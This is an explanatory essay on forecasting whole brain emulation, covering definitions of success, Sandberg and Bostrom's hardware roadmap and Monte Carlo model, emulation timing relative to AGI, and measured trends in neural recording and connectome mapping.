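# Forecasting whole brain emulation: the evidence and how complete it is

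## What whole brain emulation is and what a forecast of it must specify

Whole brain emulation is the proposed construction of a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Emulating a particular person's brain is popularly called "uploading". Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a recent review of the field, would require an emulation to include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he writes that no existing model has all of these. He still thinks an accurate fruit fly emulation is possible within three to eight years, and a human one by the late 2040s if things go well. Judging such forecasts requires a definition of success, and the field has several.

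### Neurons, wiring and the three capabilities

Neurons are brain cells that collect signals along branching fibres and pass them on. Many neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long. At a synapse, the point of contact between two neurons, a signal from one cell makes the next more or less likely to become active. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

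Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, organise their survey of the field around five species. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same authors give these sizes:

| Animal | Neurons | Volume in cubic millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*Caenorhabditis elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
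| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

Emulating any of these brains takes three capabilities. One is functional recording, the measurement of neural activity in a living animal. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but usually from no more than a few thousand cells at once. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when a neuron is active, covers far more cells but is too slow to separate individual spikes in many of them. Researchers can also run perturbation experiments, switching chosen neurons on or off, often with light, and recording how others respond. These experiments can show that one neuron drives another, not just that the two are active together. Modellers use such data to set a model's parameters and can hold some back to test its predictions.

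Researchers map the brain's structure after death. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The images show where cells touch but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that help determine how strongly a synapse acts.

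That gap matters for the remaining capability, building and running the model. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), describes a very simple model, in which a neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Each x is the activity of one neighbouring neuron, each w is the strength of the connection from it, and θ is the threshold. A connectome shows which terms belong in the sum, but the weights and the threshold have to come from other sources. Real neurons are also more complicated than the formula, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that only a few of the worm's neurons seem to spike. Schons estimates that in more realistic models, even a single neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters. He regards the shortage of data for setting them as the central obstacle, ahead of computing power.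 Once the model runs, its builders can connect it to a simulated or robotic body, which makes it an embodied model, and compare its movements with the animal's.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that many writers use interchangeably. They take the distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at whatever level of detail its builders have chosen.

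Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can learn the diarist's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new entries. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, so many different brain states are compatible with the same pages.

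Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, make a similar point with the weather. A forecaster can extrapolate statistically from the temperature and rain of previous days, or compute the movement of air currents in detail. Both methods may give the same forecast for tomorrow, but the mechanistic one should hold up better in conditions it was never adjusted for. That robustness is the practical reason to want an emulation. Good behaviour under familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model is an emulation.

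Even specialists still use the term "brain simulation" loosely. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) calls language models highly successful brain simulations, but in a later essay he denies that they are brain simulators.

### Rating a model

Since a model can be biologically accurate in one respect and crude in another, Zanichelli and colleagues use graded scales. One set concerns outputs: how complex the behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality appears, whether the model copes with situations unlike those used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. The other set concerns biology, and the table below gives the two ends of each of its scales, with Zanichelli and colleagues' requirements for a "minimal brain emulation".

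| Dimension | Lowest level | Highest level | Minimal emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Neurons covered | Part of one brain area | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | A diversity of types |
| Plasticity (change in connections) | None | Full, with growth and pruning | No requirement |
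| Neuron model | Undefined | Neuron divided into compartments | At least point neurons, which ignore the cell's shape |
| Neuromodulation (slower chemical signalling) | None | Interacting systems with feedback | No requirement |
| Timing | None or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

The authors rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. They also treat faithfulness, or how well a model's predictions match a living brain, as a separate measurement from the minimal standard, so a model that meets every requirement in the last column is only a candidate.

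A model can meet the minimal standard without being able to learn. Schons's guide sets a stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires full growth and pruning of connections, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. He still calls this list a lower bar. Because the standards differ, someone can consistently expect a minimal emulation of a fly in 2030 and a faithful one in 2045.

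Definitions of "whole brain" also vary. In the report, a model qualifies if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. On the report's website and in the later executive summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the threshold is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. For a fly with 140,000 neurons, the thresholds come to 126,000 and 133,000. Schons's guide credits a 2024 fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues with just over 127,000 neurons, which would meet the first threshold but not the second. His 2026 essay describes the same model as covering all 140,000. Recordings of living brains have so far met neither threshold, with the best covering about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm.

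### Species, detail and a test of success

A forecast of "brain emulation" therefore has to name a species, since a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. It also has to name a level of detail. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven, from equations that treat a whole population of neurons as one unit to models that track individual molecules. Each added mechanism requires more measurements and more computation. Schons raises the possibility that faithful emulation needs hundreds of molecular measurements for each neuron. If it does, a date based on wiring alone would be far too early.

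The forecaster then needs a test of success. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Koene, a neuroscientist, for his estimates. He first defined success as "social role-fit emulation", roughly a model able to fill a human social role, to keep questions of consciousness out of the answer. Linssen and Koene would score fidelity by how well a model's behaviour matches either the original individual or a stereotyped brain of its kind. These are very different targets, as the worm shows.

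The worm can learn to associate a certain temperature with food, for example, and then seek that temperature out. It does so without growing new neurons or connections, so Kaufman infers that the strengths of its connections must change. In his test, experimenters train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way. They scan both groups, build a model from each scan, and present a simulated stimulus to each model. If each model responds as its own worm did, the scan has captured something that worm had learned. Kaufman would also want to see the models learn new responses in the simulated environment.

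The test is hard to pass by accident. A generic worm model has one set of weights and gives one response, so with two groups of equal size it can match at most half of the animals. A forecaster would still have to set details such as the number of worms and how far above half the score must be. Genetically identical worms differ somewhat in their synapses, so a model might tell the groups apart by wiring rather than synaptic strength. The test would still be valid, because it measures only whether learned behaviour survives the transfer. A minimal emulation with fixed weights could pass the first part of the test if the weights came from the right worm, but it would fail the second part.

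A looser test, which asks only that a generic worm model crawl, has already been met. Kaufman cites a 2005 project in which Suzuki and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a procedure of repeated variation and selection, to find parameters that made a software worm behave in various wormlike ways. They did not have to measure those parameters in a real animal. In a later comment under his post, Kaufman still saw the same two obstacles: researchers could not read the weights of a real worm, and they did not understand how learning changes them. In 2026, Schons was still answering critics who point to the lack of a working worm emulation. Even for one species with 300 neurons, the dates for meeting the two tests are at least twenty years apart.

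The same ambiguity arose in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked about, looked for food and groomed itself. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed 91% behavioural accuracy from four ingredients: the connections between neurons, weights set by the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple spiking neuron model. The neuron model came from Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report who holds equity in Eon. None of these ingredients includes what a particular fly had learned, unless learning shows up in synapse counts. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal from the same month, quotes a neuroscientist who wanted extraordinary evidence rather than "cool visuals". The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, responded in *The risk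 of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) by asking for agreed definitions, success criteria and validation metrics. Without them, a forecaster who had predicted a fly upload by 2026 could claim to have been right and a critic could deny it, even if they agreed about what the software does.

### Dates, probabilities and conditions

A forecast should give a probability for each date. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, writes for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, that researchers could reproduce the workings of a small animal's brain within several years and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons may arrive "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or within ten years. "Could" and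 "might" are consistent with either a 5% or a 90% chance, so no outcome would show such statements to be wrong.

Forecasters usually give a median year, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The median reported in a survey is the middle answer, which doesn't show how widely the answers vary. People who think emulation will probably never happen have no median year. A forecaster can also date emulation relative to another event. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* addresses when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so its answer changes when expectations about AI change.

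Many forecasts are conditional on a stated assumption. Schons, for example, estimates that if someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s, at a cost of about one billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. His error bars add ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could push the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

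To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the reader has to account for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose the small-brain project has a 70% chance of succeeding in time, and a human emulation has a 50% chance of existing by 2049 if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The overall probability for 2049 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, so 2049 is the median year only if the project is assumed to succeed. These numbers are only an illustration, since Schons attaches no probabilities to his dates.

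Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, so he expects them to be generic, without the memories or personality of any individual. His late 2040s forecast is for a generic human brain, and he gives no date for the human equivalent of Kaufman's worms.

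## Roadmaps and probability models

A roadmap lists what a technology requires and the order in which researchers might meet those requirements. A probability model adds a range of dates for each requirement and calculates when all of them are likely to be met. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a roadmap for human brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2008 and a probability model for it on his own in 2014.

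### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) draws on a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, translate the scan into a software model, and run the model.

Sandberg and Bostrom group the necessary technologies by what drives their progress. Computers improve because they have a mass market, so past trends are some guide to future progress. Microscopy and image processing depend more on research budgets. Hardly anyone outside emulation needs to handle huge numbers of tissue blocks or estimate a neuron's parameters from its image, and Sandberg and Bostrom consider progress on these tasks the hardest to forecast. They therefore calculate dates for computer hardware and describe the rest as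 a series of milestones, from a complete inventory of a small nervous system, through emulations of an invertebrate, a mouse and a larger mammal, to emulation of a human.

The hardware dates depend on how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume "scale separation", meaning that details below some level don't matter to what happens above it. For instance, a programmer can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations without tracking the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. Since nobody knows which level it would be, they estimate the hardware needed to emulate a human brain at each of eleven levels of detail.

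The table below covers the eight levels for which they give figures for both memory and processing. FLOPS are floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, per second. The years are the earliest in which a million dollars would buy enough capacity. Processing has two because they extrapolate separately from supercomputers and from ordinary commodity computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Processing (FLOPS) | Year, supercomputers | Year, commodity computers |
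|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | by 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Small molecules and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
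| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Location of complexes in the cell | 10⁹ | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be that emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. Even within the consensus range, the projected dates for sufficient processing power run from 2019 to 2087.

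Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. The supercomputer trend supports this, giving a date of 2033. The commodity trend supports it only for a project with a very large budget, giving 2049 for a billion dollars and 2068 for a million.

### The spiking level, step by step

At level 4 the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections. Each connection takes eight bytes of memory, four to record where it leads and four to record its current state. It also takes about ten operations to update, and the model updates it a thousand times a second. The demands are therefore:

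Memory: 10¹⁵ × 8 bytes = 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8,000 terabytes

Processing: 10¹⁵ × 10 × 1,000 = 10¹⁹ FLOPS

The published table has 10¹⁸ for processing, a tenth of what its own inputs multiply to, and the published dates follow from the smaller number. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and every 6.4 years on the commodity trend. Level 3, which needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS, has the dates 2008 and 2023. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ takes three tenfold increases:

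Supercomputers: 2008 + (3 × 3.7) ≈ 2019

Commodity computers: 2023 + (3 × 6.4) ≈ 2042

Correcting the multiplication adds a fourth tenfold increase and moves the dates to about 2023 and 2048. A tenfold error therefore shifts the dates by only four to six years, which is why the authors accepted rough inputs. The same arithmetic gives their dates for animals. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a mouse emulation at any level becomes affordable 11 or 19 years earlier.

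The earlier of the two dates has passed, and hardware fell well short of the forecast. In November 2019 the fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, Summit in Tennessee, reached about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. That was less than a sixth of even the printed requirement, and Summit cost far more than a million dollars. The extrapolation's starting point explains part of the shortfall. In the supercomputer column, a million dollars buys 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008, but the machine that Sandberg and Bostrom cite for that year, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, cost about a hundred million.

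The commodity trend has done better. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives 67 trillion FLOPS for an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres, and a rental price of about two dollars an hour. At that price, a million dollars rents 57 H100s for a year, which together provide about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS. The commodity trend predicts about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 2026. The comparison is rough because it uses the price of a year's rental instead of the purchase price, but it supports the column that puts affordable spiking emulation in the 2040s.

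Brain models have lagged further behind than the hardware. According to the memo, a 2024 simulation ran 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs at about 1/120 of real speed. Nobody has a human connectome to wire such a model from.

Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that modest computer clusters could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies in some detail. In 2026, Schons still expected an accurate fly emulation to take another three to eight years. For the fly, then, computing power stopped being the obstacle long ago. The date when hardware becomes powerful enough is the earliest at which emulation could happen, and other prerequisites can delay it by decades.

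### Combining several prerequisites

An emulation becomes possible when the last prerequisite falls into place, so its arrival date T is the latest of the separate dates:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

To find the chance of emulation by a given year, a forecaster needs the chance that every prerequisite is ready by then. If the prerequisites are independent, meaning that early success with one makes early success with the others neither more nor less likely, the separate chances multiply. Suppose that scanning, functional modelling and hardware each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. The chance that all three are ready is then:

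0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If emulation depends on three independent prerequisites, each with a median date of 2050, it has only a 12.5% chance by that year. Each prerequisite would need about a 79% chance by 2050 to give emulation an even chance. A forecaster who uses the latest of several median dates as the median for emulation will therefore usually give too early a date.

In practice, prerequisites tend to advance or stall together. A surge in neuroscience funding, for instance, would help both scanning and modelling. Suppose such a surge has a 50% chance of happening, and that each of the three prerequisites has a 90% chance of being met by 2050 if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is (0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³), or 36.5%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. If the prerequisites always succeeded or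 failed together, the chance would be 50%, the highest possible. Competition for the same money could instead lower it below 12.5%.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied this formula to uncertain dates. A Monte Carlo model draws its inputs at random, computes a result and repeats the process many times, so that the spread of the results reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. Each one works like this:

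1. The program draws a level of detail, centred near level 5 of the roadmap with a spread of about one level, and looks up the processing power it requires.
2. It draws a budget for computing between a million and a billion dollars. A budget of one to ten million is as likely as one of 100 million to a billion.
3. It draws a possible future for the price of computing by resampling historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off.
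4. It finds the year in which the budget first buys the required power. If the curve levels off too low, that year never comes.
5. It draws a year within the next 30 for serious research to begin. It then adds a scanning period, typically about ten years, and a separate and much more uncertain period for neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. It takes the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

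In an invented example, a run draws level 5 and a budget of 100 million dollars, and the price curve brings the necessary hardware within that budget in 2058. Research begins in 2030. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2042, while neuroscience takes 25 and is ready in 2055. Emulation therefore arrives in 2058, when hardware, the last prerequisite, is ready. Scanning and neuroscience start in the same year, so a late start delays both, which introduces some correlation between their completion dates.

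In the successful scenarios, the median arrival date is 2064. Emulation arrives by 2053 in a quarter of them, by 2080 in three quarters, and before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware is the last prerequisite to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The 2064 median depends on two conditions. First, it excludes the 20% of scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough. If those count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% sometime between 2064 and 2080. Second, the model assumes that emulation is feasible in principle, for example that a computer can reproduce what brains do and that a scan can capture the relevant details. Sandberg thinks nobody can estimate the probability of that, so he leaves it out. If it were 75%, the 40% would fall to 30%.

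The curve chosen for the price of computing matters even more. Sandberg reports results for two other versions, one with an older set of price data and one with a pure exponential curve, which never levels off.

| Price data and curve | First quarter arrive by | Median | Three quarters arrive by | Scenarios in which hardware never suffices | Most frequent last prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
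| Newer data, S-shaped | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
| Older data, S-shaped | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None in principle | Hardware |

The older data give the earliest median but the most failures. This is probably partly a selection effect. When computing levels off early, only scenarios with modest requirements succeed, and those tend to succeed soon. With failures included, the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25%. It never reaches 50%, so the unconditional forecast based on the older data has no median year.

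In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson criticized the version with the older data. He accepted that computing prices might fall more slowly, but found it wildly implausible that they would soon stop falling for good. That would mean that, for ages, a brain grown in a womb would compute a mind more cheaply than any factory-made device. He also pointed out that a fixed ceiling on the project's budget implies an end to economic growth.

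His objection applies mainly to the scenarios that never reach the required computing power. The exponential version has no price floor, so it always reaches that power eventually. Yet its median date is 2115 instead of 2064, because a single exponential follows the slow long-run trend in prices and misses the faster improvement after 2000. Sandberg writes that alternative data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically. That may be true of his general conclusion, that emulation could go from very unlikely to quite likely within a few decades, but the median date moves by half a century even when the assumptions about the brain stay the same.

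Which prerequisite comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals while waiting for computers big enough for a human. If neuroscience is last, the field may appear stuck for years and then succeed suddenly, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies. The 35% share for neuroscience is weak evidence about which will happen, because Sandberg doubts that anyone can estimate how long such open-ended research will take. He describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, but sees merit in letting other people see and replace them.

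### Prerequisites that forecasts leave out

Adding a prerequisite to the formula can make the arrival date later but never earlier, so a forecast that omits one is either right by luck or too early. Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall* that most forecasts of emulation make this mistake. He describes emulation as depending on a network of technologies, each with its own prerequisites, and says that most forecasters consider only a fraction of the network. The rest may contain bottlenecks, technologies that develop slowly enough to delay the whole project.

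Sandberg and Bostrom had thought the technologies overlapped and supported one another so much that the field had no obvious bottleneck, although they added that slow progress in one area could hold back others. Alstott replies in effect that bottlenecks need not be obvious, and that finding them early would let researchers work on the technologies that determine when emulation arrives.

He also shows that forecasters can identify a bottleneck even from noisy forecasts. For example, if three technologies are expected in 2040, 2045 and 2080, and each estimate could be off by up to ten years, the third will still arrive last, though its exact date is uncertain.

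Sandberg's own model has similar omissions. Its arrival dates don't account for energy costs, although he calculates that most of his emulations would use far more energy than a biological brain, and some would use more than the world's electricity production in 2010.

He also counts only processing power, because he expects enough memory to be available many years earlier. In the 2026 memo, memory is the larger burden. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program can save a great deal of processing by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, but it must still hold the state of every synapse in memory. The memo's estimate for one human emulation is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At those prices, a million dollars would run it for between half a day and two days.

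A more serious omission is that the 2008 roadmap does not list functional recording separately among the capabilities that emulation requires, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as a field of its own. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers might work out what a neuron does from its image, but they listed this as one of their main uncertainties. If images are not enough, the roughly ten years that the 2014 model allows for scanning cover only part of the data collection.

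In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) examined whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They identified four technologies it would require: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment. They were most uncertain about whether engineers would develop tiny probes that could gather data from neurons throughout a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged that the most likely was one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

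That is a weaker forecast than it may seem. The most likely of four scenarios could have a probability of only 30%, and their abstract attaches no number to it. Still, it brings out something that a single list of prerequisites hides. The roadmap assumes that researchers will slice and image a dead brain, while Eth and colleagues give great weight to measurements inside a living one. If either route could lead to emulation, each has its own latest prerequisite, and the forecast should take the earlier of the two results:

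T = min(latest date on route A, latest date on route B)

A bottleneck on one route delays emulation only if the other route is even slower. Sandberg avoids this problem by modelling what scanning achieves rather than how it works, but then has no particular technology from which to estimate its speed.

### Emulation before or after advanced AI

The 2026 memo starts with a simpler division, in which an emulation needs both scanning and "functionalization." Scanning means reading the state of a particular brain, including which neurons connect and how strongly. Functionalization means discovering the rules for how neurons respond to signals and change over time. The author compares the information from a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network.

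The memo treats scanning as very expensive but feasible. Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. In expansion microscopy, a cheaper method, researchers swell the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. The author estimates that this could cut the work to about 16,000 microscope-years and cost around four billion dollars. That estimate combines the sample preparation of one existing system with the speed of another, whose resolution is not yet fine enough.

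Functionalization is less certain. The author thinks researchers can probably work out the rules for signalling over milliseconds to seconds. The rules for learning over hours and days are much harder to study because today's sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they cannot follow a synapse as it changes. Researchers would have to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and read out their molecular state. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, so the author cannot tell whether scanning or functionalization will be the bottleneck.

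The memo gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date for human emulation in a world without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The main support is Schons's conditional late-2040s estimate for a generic brain, which the author takes to mean one that cannot learn. An emulation that preserves a person and keeps learning would presumably come later. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and so concludes that AGI will almost certainly come first.

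After AGI the calculation changes. The author assumes that superintelligent AI would remove every obstacle that isn't physical. Tracing neurons through images would become essentially free, and AI would design the experiments. What remains is a sequence of physical steps:

- functionalization, 3–12 months, because each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature
- validation on at least one mouse brain, 2–4 months
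- the human scan, 2–4 months

Each step largely depends on the one before, so the "latest date" formula no longer applies and the durations must be added, which gives 7 to 20 months. The memo itself gives about six months as a very optimistic minimum and more than a year as realistic, while its summary gives "several years after AGI".

Finishing the scan in three months would also require about 64,000 microscopes, and manufacturers currently produce a few hundred comparable ones a year. The author expects factories to build them while the functional work is under way. If building them took three years instead, manufacturing time would determine the date.

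Schons is more sceptical about how far AI can speed up the work. He expects it to accelerate some tasks enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of dependent steps, each of which can fail. He also stresses that chemistry and physics limit how fast people can process tissue, and that much of the skill comes from years of lab work. The memo's author agrees with him about the years before AGI. But if the unavoidable physical work takes only 7 to 20 months, money and intelligence must be able to shorten most of the two decades in Schons's forecast. The two positions are compatible only if AGI brings much more money and intelligence. The post-AGI estimate therefore depends mainly on how many attempts at the physical steps will fail, and the memo allows for only a few failures.

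Commenters on the memo did little to test these numbers. One called its conclusion correct and important, but advised the author to explain at the top how they had used AI. The author had relied heavily on the language model Claude for calculations and writing, and added a note saying that the ideas were their own and that Claude had written most of the appendices. Those appendices contain many of the cost estimates.

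A separate essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, challenges a different assumption, that emulation research has little effect on when AGI arrives. The memo's author estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, reasoning that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The essay argues that partial progress towards emulation would reveal useful facts about how brains work, which AI developers could exploit long before anyone had a working emulation. If the essay is right, faster progress on emulation would also bring AGI closer, so a forecaster could not estimate the two dates separately and then compare them.

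## Measured trends in recording, mapping and cost

A lack of data about brains now limits whole brain emulation more than a lack of computing power does, so forecasters who follow computing prices also track how many neurons researchers can record at once, how large a connectome they can map, and how much each mapped neuron costs. All three have improved at least a hundredfold. But the data behind these trends are sparse, and the choice of what to measure can shift a projected date by decades.

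### Recording

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. A simple count exaggerates the advantage of calcium imaging, which is much slower than recording with electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues adapt a 2022 chart by Anne Urai and colleagues to allow for this. They multiply the number of neurons, N, by the number of useful samples per second, f, and count at most 200 samples per second:

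data rate = N × min(f, 200)

Without the cap, electrodes would dominate the chart, because they take thousands of samples a second. A complete recording would have a rate of 200 times the number of neurons in the animal. The table applies the formula to four recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Data rate | Share of a complete recording |
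|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, head neurons | 150 | 1.7 | 255 | 0.4% |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | 70,000 | 1 | 70,000 | 0.35% |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 25,000–33,000 | 200 | 5–6.6 million | 25–33% |
| Mouse cortex, calcium imaging | 1 million | 2 | 2 million | 0.014% |

Voltage imaging uses a protein that responds to a neuron's voltage, which makes it fast enough to detect single spikes. The result in the table comes from one fish, and the technique is still in development.

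Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of the best recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Other summaries imply slower growth. Muir, writing for the Allen Institute, describes a hundredfold rise in the number of neurons recorded over 25 years, or a doubling every 3.8 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives a figure of fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or a doubling every 4.3 years.

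The mouse recording in the table would have to improve 7,000-fold to cover the whole brain. That is almost 13 doublings, which would take 33 years at the fastest of these rates and 55 at the slowest. The starting point is also uncertain. Schons writes that researchers can sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, ten times the speed in the table, but his rounded total of a million samples a second fits the table's speed better. A tenfold difference in starting speed changes these estimates by 9 to 14 years.

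The formula also leaves out how long a recording lasts. In every species, the longest recordings cover at most a hundredth of the animal's life. A high rate in one species also doesn't mean that researchers can record another. The mouse recording collects 33 times as much data per second as a complete worm recording would need, yet nobody has recorded every neuron in a worm. Schons attributes this to the worm's movement. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings by nearly twice that distance every second, while its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

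### Physical limits in mammals

In mammals, the main obstacle to optical recording is that brain tissue scatters light. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light to reach deeper than ordinary ones, can image neurons 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse brain. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres. Surgeons can replace the top of a mouse's skull with curved glass, but that gives access to only about a million neurons, all in the cortex. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

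Imaging depth is a much bigger problem in humans. If a human brain were a smooth ball, a microscope that could see 1.3 millimetres in from every side would reach only about 6% of its volume.

Speed is also limited. Most two-photon microscopes scan tissue point by point, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each. A stronger laser gives a clearer signal in that time, but it heats the tissue and eventually damages it.

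Electrodes can record at any depth, but inserting them damages living tissue, which limits how many a brain can hold. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, worked around this limit by spreading its recordings over many animals, covering 267 brain areas with 547 probe insertions in 115 mice. The combined data describes mice in general and doesn't include a complete recording of any one mouse's brain.

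Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using this to predict activity in mammals from their connectomes. A forecast for mice or humans that relies on this plan also depends on finding a reliable way to infer what neurons do from dead tissue. Schons calls the approach speculative and underexplored, and it has no record of past progress to extrapolate from.

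### The largest connectomes

Mapping does not face the same limits, because researchers can slice dead tissue and image it for as long as they need. The table lists landmark maps by year of publication, with sizes from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Year | Tissue | Size | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 300 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses | Complete, but combined from five animals |
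| 2020 | Female fly, about half the central brain | 22,000 neurons, 20 million synapses | Extensive |
| 2024 | Female fly, whole brain | 140,000 neurons, 50 million synapses | Complete |
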